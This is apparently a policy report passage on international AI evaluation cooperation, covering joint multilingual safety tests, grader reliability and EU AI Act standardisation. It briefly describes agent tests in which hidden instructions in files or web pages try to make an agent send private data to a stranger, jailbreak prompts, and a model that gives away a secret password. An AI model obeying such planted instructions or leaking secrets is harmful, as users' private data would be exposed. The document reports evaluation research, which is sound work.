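| Subject | Arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Responses to harmful requests | Data leaks, fraud and hacking by AI agents |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | 10 | 9 for leaks and fraud |
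| Size | Three public collections of questions | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, and 119 hacking challenges |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same questions to the same model, Llama 3.1 405B from the American company Meta. They chose easy tests because they wanted to compare procedures rather than learn anything new about the model. One test consisted of primary-school maths problems. All three institutes told the model to reason step by step and showed it eight worked examples, but the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one.

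The engineers could find the cause only by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes' software differed in how it extracted the final answer from the text and how much text it let the model write. If a model correctly works out that a shop has 12 apples left but reaches the length limit before it writes "12", the software marks the answer wrong. After the institutes fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which was 1.4 percentage points above the British score of 94.8%.

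In a reading comprehension test, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving the instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. In the third exercise, however, changing the prompt had no significant effect on hacking. How much a setting matters therefore depends on the model and the task, so a standard that specifies the important settings for one test may specify the wrong ones for the next.

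The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### What happened in other languages

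Three months later, nine members tested how two models respond to harmful requests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the prompts, and native speakers at the other institutes judged the answers.

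Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The average rates for most languages were slightly lower than for English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The gaps were larger on jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

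The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The tools were simulated. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third kind tested whether the agent was careful, for example by asking it to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

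The agents did much worse than the chat models had. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one agent passed an average of 46% of tasks across the nine languages, and the other passed 23%. Overall, pass rates were only slightly higher in English. The weaker agent passed 35% of tasks in French and 24% in English, while the stronger one did better in English. The network's members ran each test only once, and with 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

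A pass also meant different things in different tasks. An agent could fail by obeying a criminal, refusing an innocent user or being unable to use its tools, so a regulator who saw only the overall pass rate could not tell a dangerous agent from an incompetent one. For this reason, France's institute recommended reporting results separately for each kind of task.

### How well automated graders agreed with people

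A test with thousands of answers in ten languages takes people a long time to grade, so evaluators increasingly use a second model as the grader. For governments to compare results, the grader has to be equally reliable in every language. The Network checked this in both of its larger exercises by having people grade the same answers.

In February 2025, the grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, it disagreed on no more than 5%. The two graders that the members used to assess the agents in July 2025 disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, according to the Network's shorter account of the exercise. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The most likely explanation for the increase is that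 agents are harder to grade, but the comparison does not prove this because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

Suppose people would accept 70 out of 100 answers from a model in English and 70 out of 100 in Japanese. If the grader disagrees with them on 5 English answers and 19 Japanese answers, always by accepting answers they would reject, it will pass 75% of the answers in English and 89% in Japanese. The model will look 14 percentage points safer in Japanese, even though it is equally safe in both languages.

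The graders were usually too lenient. Most often, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the grader accepted the warning as enough. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It declined to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", which gave it away, and the grader marked this as a success. In Farsi, models often explain before refusing, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite, and the grader missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer.

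Subtracting the same amount everywhere would not correct these errors. In Mandarin, both graders in the third exercise were stricter than people. In February 2025, the grader also gave different verdicts on nearly identical English and Farsi ballads about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The man was called Caleb in the English ballad and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

Human grading also has weaknesses. Reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers to check each other's work. When an automated grade differs from a human one, the automated grade is therefore not always wrong.

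### Why a method designed in English may fail elsewhere

These results suggest that a test written by a few governments may not work for everyone. The American and British institutes could agree completely on how to grade answers in English, and their method would still give misleading results in Japanese. They might never find out, because the faulty scores would look as precise as any others.

A translated test may also measure something different from the original. Canada's institute tested Cantonese, and the models rarely answered entirely in that language. One answered half the prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. In French, a model received a coded question about the first crewed moon landing and an instruction to avoid subjects such as space travel. It wrongly decoded the question as one about the largest country in the world, and its answer counted as acceptable only because of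 that mistake.

The raw scores for agents in Farsi could also mislead a country that relied on them, by suggesting that agents are safer in Farsi than in English. The agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi, but the Canadian team found that they were also worse at using their tools and often began a harmful task without managing to finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

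Local knowledge changed the tasks as well as the grading. Kenya's fraud tasks included the phone company Safaricom and its mobile payment service M-Pesa, which millions of Kenyans use in place of a bank. When Singapore's team translated these tasks into Hindi, it replaced these with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service. An American or British team might also have thought of mobile payments, but most of the other tasks came from public collections produced largely by researchers who write in English.

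The exercises partly support an argument that defenders of bilateral arrangements can make, which is that a small group of governments could hire translators instead of adding members. Canada tested models in Farsi without Iran's participation, and Singapore tested them in Hindi without India's. Both found problems that an English test would have missed. Good tests in many languages need people who speak those languages, but the governments of the countries where they are spoken do not have to be members.

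Testers who know a language still have to decide whose rules a test should apply. The Cantonese prompts used the vocabulary of Hong Kong, but the reviewer judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless under Canadian law. In the agent tests, reviewers disagreed about whether it is acceptable to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A society, rather than a translator, has to answer such questions, so wider participation would affect what the test counts as safe.

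### Faults that a shared test can spread

The three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025 started from the same challenges and settings. This removed the main reason the American and British results from 2024 were hard to compare, but it also meant that the faults in those challenges and settings affected all three members' tests.

The instructions for one challenge were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the scores probably understate what they could do, and three governments that run the same faulty test will get similar wrong results.

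More participants make such faults easier to find, if they examine the test as well as run it. Institutes from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU read records of the agents' attempts and looked for different kinds of failure. The exercise's report still contains some mistakes. For example, its statistical analysis attributes the fall in performance at higher temperatures to Model E, but its summary of findings attributes it to Model F.

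The members found that doubling the computing budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra success, and they suggested setting the limit just past the point where more tokens stop helping. They added that more capable models might need more. Later British tests with much larger budgets confirmed this, so the original finding is now out of date.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

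The United States launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST's launch fact sheet, the Network would "drive alignment" and build a scientific basis for trustworthy AI. The US then took no part in the two larger exercises. It still had some influence on them, because the members who tested models' hacking abilities in July 2025 used CAISI's software to run the Cybench challenges.

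CAISI hosted the Network again in December 2025, when members met companies and researchers in San Diego. That month the Network took its present name, which omits the word "safety". The new name describes its work more accurately, since the joint exercises had mostly examined how to measure models, not how to make them safe. It also fits the change of purpose at the American and British institutes, which have also dropped the word from their names.

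In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. Some of the points would be hard to oppose, such as that an evaluation needs a clear objective. Others set requirements that a reader can check. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should estimate the uncertainty of their results, describe each test separately and give enough detail for others to repeat it. The last point is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. The members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and they left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the capability it measures could cause harm.

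The British and American governments presented this text differently. UK AISI wrote about shared ways to understand AI systems across borders. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It added that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Nothing in the eight points is specifically American, and a Chinese laboratory could follow all of them. But China's government would find it harder to adopt a text that the US describes in this way.

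### The best-practice guide of July 2026

The Network completed its first guidance document at a meeting of its members in Seoul in July 2026, where companies and civil society organisations joined the discussions. The guide is for "third-party evaluators", organisations that test models they did not develop. It draws mostly on texts and tools that a few members already had.

| Source | Where it comes from | What it contributes |
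|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests | United States | Principles for designing a test, and further detail on almost every step |
| Inspect, a software platform | United Kingdom | A way to run tests and record results |
| Protocol for finding out the most a model can do | United Kingdom | Rules for separating practice questions from final ones |
| Moonshot, a software platform, and a "starter kit" for testing | Singapore | A second way to run tests, and advice on grading |
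| Paper on analysing records of tests | United Kingdom and United States | Methods for finding errors and cheating |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | A footnote on what makes a test valid |

The guide refers readers to the American draft about ten times, though some terms differ between the two texts. The Network calls the work of finding out what a model can really do "capability elicitation", while NIST calls it "performance optimisation". The guide mentions both terms, so readers can match them.

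The Network's guide advises evaluators not to adjust their prompts using the final test questions, because this could inflate the score. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the test and 20–30% for the final score. The guide treats these figures as a rule of thumb, so two institutes could follow it and still divide the same questions differently.

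The guide leaves out much of what the nine members studied together. It does not cover tests of safeguards, the subject of the second exercise, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, the subject of the third. It also omits "propensity" tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step in the hacking example and still not know whether a score of 53% is a reason to delay a release.

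The guide also gives no advice on testing in more than one language, although this was one of the eight points of February. It does keep the most important lesson about automated graders, that evaluators should compare the graders' verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. But it does not mention that graders may be less reliable in some languages, so an evaluator could reasonably think it was enough to check the grader on English answers alone.

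In the Network's defence, this is a first document for organisations that are new to testing, and most of them will start with automated tests of capabilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will next work on guidance for testing agents. Three members have also published their own answers to some of the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to test when money is short. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a fourth joint exercise, so the newer guidance may rest more on discussion and individual members' work than on tests that all members have tried.

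### How much alignment ten members reached

The Network has partly reached level 1, a shared vocabulary, because its guide defines common terms and notes where others use different ones. Its members reached level 3, common test methods, within particular exercises. The clearest case was the maths problems of November 2024, where three institutes initially got different results and then traced the causes. The guide does not ensure common methods in future tests, because it leaves too many choices to the evaluator.

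There are also signs of level 4, the mutual acceptance of results. In the second and third exercises, most members analysed answers that Singapore had produced on its own computers, so they trusted Singapore to run the tests properly. But this was research, and no company's product depended on the outcome. None of the Network's documents commits a member to accept another's test in place of its own, and none sets a threshold (level 5).

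The exercises also cannot isolate the effect of wider participation. The number of institutes rose from three to nine between the first exercise and the second, but the models, tasks and subject changed too. No one had only two or three institutes design the same multilingual test to see how many of the problems they would have missed.

The evidence about non-members is even weaker, because all ten members chose to join and other governments may be less willing to cooperate. Most members are rich countries or close partners of the United States. Kenya is the only member from Africa, and there are none from Latin America or the Middle East. China and India, where many speakers of the tested languages live, are not members either.

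Non-members could adopt some of this work cheaply, since Inspect and Moonshot are free to use and the prompts from the second exercise are public. Laboratories in India and Brazil could try the method by independently following the guide to test a model that the members had already tested, then comparing the scores. If the scores matched, the method would have worked for countries that did not write it, though their governments would still have to decide whether to use it.

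## The EU AI Act as an alternative model

The governments in the Network have developed methods for testing AI models without requiring any company to take the tests. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, instead first set legal duties for companies in all 27 member states and left the technical detail to standards, most of which had not been written yet. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies from outside the EU must follow the same rules when they sell there.

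The member states therefore agreed on the same duties (level 5 on the scale of alignment) before they had common methods for checking them (level 3).

### How a standard gains legal force

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software in the EU that ranks job applicants. Article 17 of the Act requires it to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The article lists the subjects that the procedures must cover, but not in enough detail for an engineer or an inspector to work from. A harmonised standard supplies the detail in five steps:

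1. The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a request, with a deadline and a list of the legal requirements that the standards must cover. For high-risk AI it asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology (CENELEC) draft the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21.
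3. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard properly covers the legal requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If the Toronto company followed a cited standard on quality management, it would be presumed to comply with Article 17, but it would still have to show that its data were good enough. It could also ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way, usually with more work and less certainty.

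The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. This puts the Commission in a difficult position, as Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* (2026). The Commission needs the experts' technical knowledge, but a question such as how much bias is acceptable in an AI system is not technical. It has responded by following JTC 21 more closely than it follows most committees. Seven of its officials had registered as observers by February 2026, according to its reply that month to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials cannot vote and do not draft, but they advise the experts on what the law requires. If a cited standard later proves inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to withdraw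 the citation.

### EN 18286 and the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five steps. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025 and opened it to public comment until 22 January 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then approved it in a formal vote, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that its citation took effect on 14 October 2026.

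EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control over a product's whole life cycle among the standard's subjects. Two companies could follow such a standard carefully and still sell hiring software with very different error rates. The EU therefore also needs its planned standards on accuracy and bias, which are unfinished.

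ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, already described a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The European Commission says Europe prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law, and CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full under a long-standing agreement between the two bodies. But when the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, it found "foundational differences" from the Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

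ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the Toronto company found that its software often rejected qualified applicants over 55, ISO/IEC 42001 would lead it to assess the effect on those applicants, but the company would largely set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. Under the Act, it would have to reduce the harm to an acceptable level even if older applicants never complained and the company lost nothing.

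This is a good reason not to give ISO/IEC 42001 legal force unchanged, but a weaker reason to write a separate standard, because European bodies can adopt international standards with amendments. Peter Brown, a standards specialist, complains in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* that the Commission rarely looks first for existing standards that would suffice. The Toronto company may now have to satisfy EN 18286 for its European customers and ISO/IEC 42001 for customers elsewhere who ask for it. The two standards overlap, so a good mapping between them would let the company reuse many of its documents.

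### Missed deadlines and the dispute over consensus

The Commission first requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat to national governments, gives it as August 2026. Even if the later date is correct, only EN 18286 met the deadline.

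In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry went well.

Within days, the leaders of several standards projects asked the boards to restore the usual process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports their argument that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, summarises the dispute and notes that the drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. These are the subjects on which people are most likely to disagree about values as well as engineering.

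CEN and CENELEC replied that the full working groups could still comment on the drafts and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. But CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* also explains that when there is no formal vote, JTC 21 deals with those comments in the next version. Suppose a disability organisation pointed out during the enquiry that a draft bias test overlooked people who use screen readers. The standard could still be published with that fault, and the Commission might cite it before the experts corrected it.

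EN 18286 did not take this shortcut, because its working group had already agreed on the text and the national bodies still voted on it. In July 2026, Danish Standards expected the computer vision standard to go to a new vote too. The warnings about lost consensus therefore apply mainly to the other delayed drafts, and nobody can judge those warnings until the standards appear.

According to Brown, the main international AI committee, SC 42, also responded to the measures by pausing "parallel development", in which European and international experts write one standard together. Brown wrote soon after the decision and did not know how long the pause would last. Joint projects matter to alignment because about 20 of SC 42's 82 standards, published or in progress, also belonged to the European programme, by Hennessy and Mügge's count.

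### The Digital Omnibus

The delay left companies facing legal requirements in August 2026 with no harmonised standards to follow. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. The original proposal made the new dates depend on whether standards or other aids were ready (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The European Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates.

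| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or other aids are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after they are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
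| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | Six months later | 2 December 2026 |

According to the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, decided on 29 June. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) attributes the changes mainly to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking products. The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act but also added new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

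Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 took less than six months from the end of its public enquiry to adoption, and another three months to gain legal force. The public enquiry on the risk management standard ended on 30 July 2026. At the same pace, companies could rely on that standard from about April 2027, more than seven months before the rules for hiring software apply.

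The standards on bias and data quality are on a tighter schedule. In July 2026 Danish Standards expected the public enquiries on them to begin in September. If each enquiry lasts twelve weeks and the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, companies will have the standards around September 2027, about three months before they need them. Skipping the formal vote would save time, but the more disputed drafts may lack the unanimous working group support that EN 18286 had.

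If the standards are late again or inadequate, the Commission can itself write "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends reserving them for exceptional cases, with safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. Common specifications would probably be quicker, but they would move decisions from a large committee to a single institution.

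### Whether inclusion caused the delay

JTC 21's secretariat said the work took time partly because the committee included different views. It also said that many of the experts were new to drafting standards and that the subject was technically complex and had no precedent. More than 1,000 experts have joined the committee. A small group of engineers would surely have produced a text sooner.

The history of EN 18286 suggests that inclusion was not the main cause of delay. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that an association of small businesses chairs the working group that wrote the standard, and that the European consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the start. The group still finished first. It had an advantage, though, because its subject was quality management systems, which companies have used for decades, while nobody had a comparable model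 for testing whether an AI system respects fundamental rights.

European standards are also often late on subjects that attract much less public interest. The newsletter adamleonsmith points out that manufacturers of wireless devices waited until 2025 for standards on certain cybersecurity duties. The revision of one cement standard has taken over a decade, according to the newsletter, and human rights organisations are unlikely to have caused that delay.

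The original deadline may have been the largest problem. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on a new technology, although an average European standard takes six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It also sent the request 14 months before the final Act was published, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 a little over three years after the first request, which is fast for a European standard.

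Wide participation probably explains part of the delay on bias and datasets, where the participants want different things. Excluding some of them would have produced a text sooner but left the disagreement unsettled, which could have led to lawsuits or objections from member states. The drawbacks of wide participation are also easier to see than its benefits, because when a consumer group gets a fault removed from a draft, no one sees the harm it could have caused.

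The openness of the process is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the committee and that the public cannot see its minutes or find out whom its experts work for. The Commission replied that it does not have information about the experts' employers, and that drafts are not part of EU law until it cites them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, welcomed the efforts at inclusion in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, but said that important questions about transparency remained. In November she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A government in Africa or Latin America that wanted to know why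 JTC 21 had chosen one test over another would face the same difficulty as the campaigners.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission has requested some harmonised standards, but by October 2026 it had still not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The American and British institutes test models of this kind. Developers of these models rely instead on a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

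Independent experts wrote the code in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups from September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The chairs controlled the drafting and did not need the participants' consensus, which helps to explain why the code took ten months while EN 18286 took three years.

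The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most capable models and covers risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

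Most of the signatories with the most capable models were therefore American companies, although their government had no part in adopting the code and opposed European regulation of this kind. They had good reason to sign, because the Act's duties apply to them in Europe with or without the code, and following it is the easiest way to show compliance. Meta must meet the same legal duties by its own methods. The code is weaker than a harmonised standard in that it gives no presumption of conformity.

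The code is also less precise than a technical standard. One of its commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks, and to provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a separate study of how to interpret that commitment and includes a detailed checklist. If companies need a study to understand who should be responsible for a risk, two signatories could easily have read the commitment differently.

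The code requires developers to evaluate their models thoroughly but does not specify the tasks, prompts or scoring. Methods from the American and British institutes or the Network could fill this gap. The AI Office already takes part in the Network's tests, so a method designed by two or three governments could enter European practice without a new law. Bilateral tests would then have an authority that can act on their results, which they have lacked so far.

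### Comparison with California's SB 53

California passed SB 53, its own law on the most capable models, in September 2025, less than three months after the code appeared. The law has been in force since January 2026. Both texts require large developers to write down how they assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious incidents.

| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
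| Legal status | A voluntary way to meet duties under the Act | Binding |
| Usual threshold for a model | More than 10^25 computing operations in training | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | The developer gives it to the AI Office | The developer publishes it |
| Tests by outsiders | Generally required, with exceptions | The developer discloses how far it used them |
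| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | $1 million per violation |

A developer could use much of the same safety framework in the EU and California, which brings the two systems close to compatibility. But their training-compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would normally fall under the stricter European rules and outside the California law. A developer would also have to report a fatal incident to the European authorities within 10 days, but could have 15 days in California if the danger had passed.

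The similarity could come from existing industry practice rather than from California copying Brussels. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and some already had them. The code and SB 53 both later turned this industry practice into official requirements. In this case, companies seem to have done more than either government to create the common form, and smaller countries had little influence on it.

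### How far the Act has spread

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", describes two ways European rules spread. Companies may apply the rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much, or other governments may copy them into their own laws. The first requires a large market and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

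AI products are easier to divide between markets than Bradford's theory requires. In September 2024 Meta published models that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU. A developer can also easily switch off a feature for European users. A company's working practices are harder to divide. The Toronto company would find it hard to train its engineers to document a product to one standard for Germany and a lower one for Canada, so EN 18286 may spread through companies more easily than rules about what a product can do.

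Several governments have adopted laws or bills that resemble the Act.

| Country | Status | What resembles the Act | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loans, and labels for AI-generated content | No list of banned uses; a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Vietnam | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Risk levels, and conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Three levels of risk, and much more emphasis on building up domestic industry |
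| Brazil | The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house | A ban on "excessive" risks and special duties for high-risk uses | Broader rights for people whom AI decisions affect, and payment for the use of copyrighted works |

These similarities are too close to be accidental, and all three countries discussed the European law while drafting their own. But they borrowed its categories, not its technical standards. South Korea and Vietnam could not have copied EN 18286, because CEN and CENELEC adopted it only in July 2026, after both countries' laws were in force. If South Korea and the EU both call hiring software risky but test it differently, they share some vocabulary (level 1) and perhaps some duties, but the developer still needs two tests.

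South Korea also borrowed selectively. It set the threshold for its safety duties on very large models at 10^26 operations, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Japan departed further from the Act with its AI law of May 2025, which has no risk categories or fines, although Japan has a long record of cooperating with Europe on technology rules.

The EU's earlier influence through the idea of "trustworthy AI" is better documented. Hennessy and Mügge describe how an expert group advising the Commission promoted the idea in 2019, and how the phrase later appeared in other countries' strategies and in the work of the OECD and ISO.

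### American pressure on the Act

A law can also lose influence if lawmakers seem ready to weaken it. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

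The evidence is mixed on whether the Omnibus was a concession to Washington. The standards were late, and European businesses also wanted more time. Niestadt reports that associations representing Europe's telecommunications companies asked for an even longer delay, until a year after the standards were in place. An association of smaller companies wanted the dates to depend on the standards, as the Commission had proposed. Consumer groups and other campaigners objected to the changes.

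The details of the final law also fit poorly with the idea that American pressure was the main cause of the delay. The rules that most directly affect the largest American developers are those for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. The Commission's power to fine these developers began as planned on 2 August 2026. However, CCIA Europe, an association whose members include large American technology companies, had asked for the fixed dates for high-risk systems that the final law contains. American pressure may have made a delay more attractive to European politicians without being the reason they needed one.

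The delay could still reduce the Act's influence abroad. Governments that admired its rules on high-risk systems in 2024 won't be able to see how they work in practice until 2028. South Korea has had similar rules in force since January 2026, so countries looking for practical experience may learn from South Korea first.

### A common reference or a bloc standard

Supporters can reasonably call the Act a common reference. It gives 27 countries one set of duties, and a company that meets them can sell in all 27. Foreign legislators have borrowed its categories, and foreign companies have signed its code of practice. European and international experts have written some standards together, and Britain still belongs to the European standards system despite leaving the EU. Outsiders can also learn from the Act because it is published, but they have no access to the private hacking challenges that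 the American and British institutes used in 2024.

Brown's article gives the opposite reading, because national bodies from outside Europe have no vote on European standards, even when their companies depend on the European market. European countries get "two bites at the cherry" because they vote on both the European and international versions. Brown works for an American law firm and the article is an opinion piece, but its point about voting is correct. A Kenyan company that sells hiring software in France would have to meet standards that Kenya had no vote on, just as it would if the United States and Britain had written them.

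European officials are open about wanting to lead. When the Commission proposed a reform of its standards system in October 2026, its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné said that Europe must "set the rules, rather than simply follow standards designed elsewhere". This is close to the American aim of dominating AI standards, although the European process gives civil society a much larger role. Brown warns that China could use the same argument to promote its own standards.

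The Act is therefore a common reference for classifying AI systems by risk, but its methods for checking them are so far standard only within the EU. It involves more countries and many more groups outside government than a bilateral arrangement does, but almost all of those countries are European. Wider participation also does not guarantee alignment. More than 50 countries take part in the international committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, yet the Commission rejected the standard after finding that it did not fit EU law.

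The proposed reform would change both sides of this balance. According to EUbusiness, it aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, and would require the standards bodies to ensure that small companies, academics and civil society can participate effectively. It would also let the EU make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under certain conditions. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* quotes researchers who want to go further and let the Commission preside over drafting where standards support digital laws, to limit the influence of powerful companies. That could protect the public interest inside Europe but would not by itself help governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's. A test method that Kenya helped to write through the Network might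 reach European law under the proposed rule on outside specifications, if Parliament and the member states accept that rule.

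## International standards bodies and who writes their standards

Kenya can already help write standards that other countries use, through a system older than bilateral AI safety arrangements. Its national standards body belongs to ISO, and any member of ISO or its electrical counterpart, the IEC, may join the committee that writes their AI standards. The rules are far more open than those of a bilateral arrangement, but a country needs money and experts to take part.

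### How ISO and IEC make a standard

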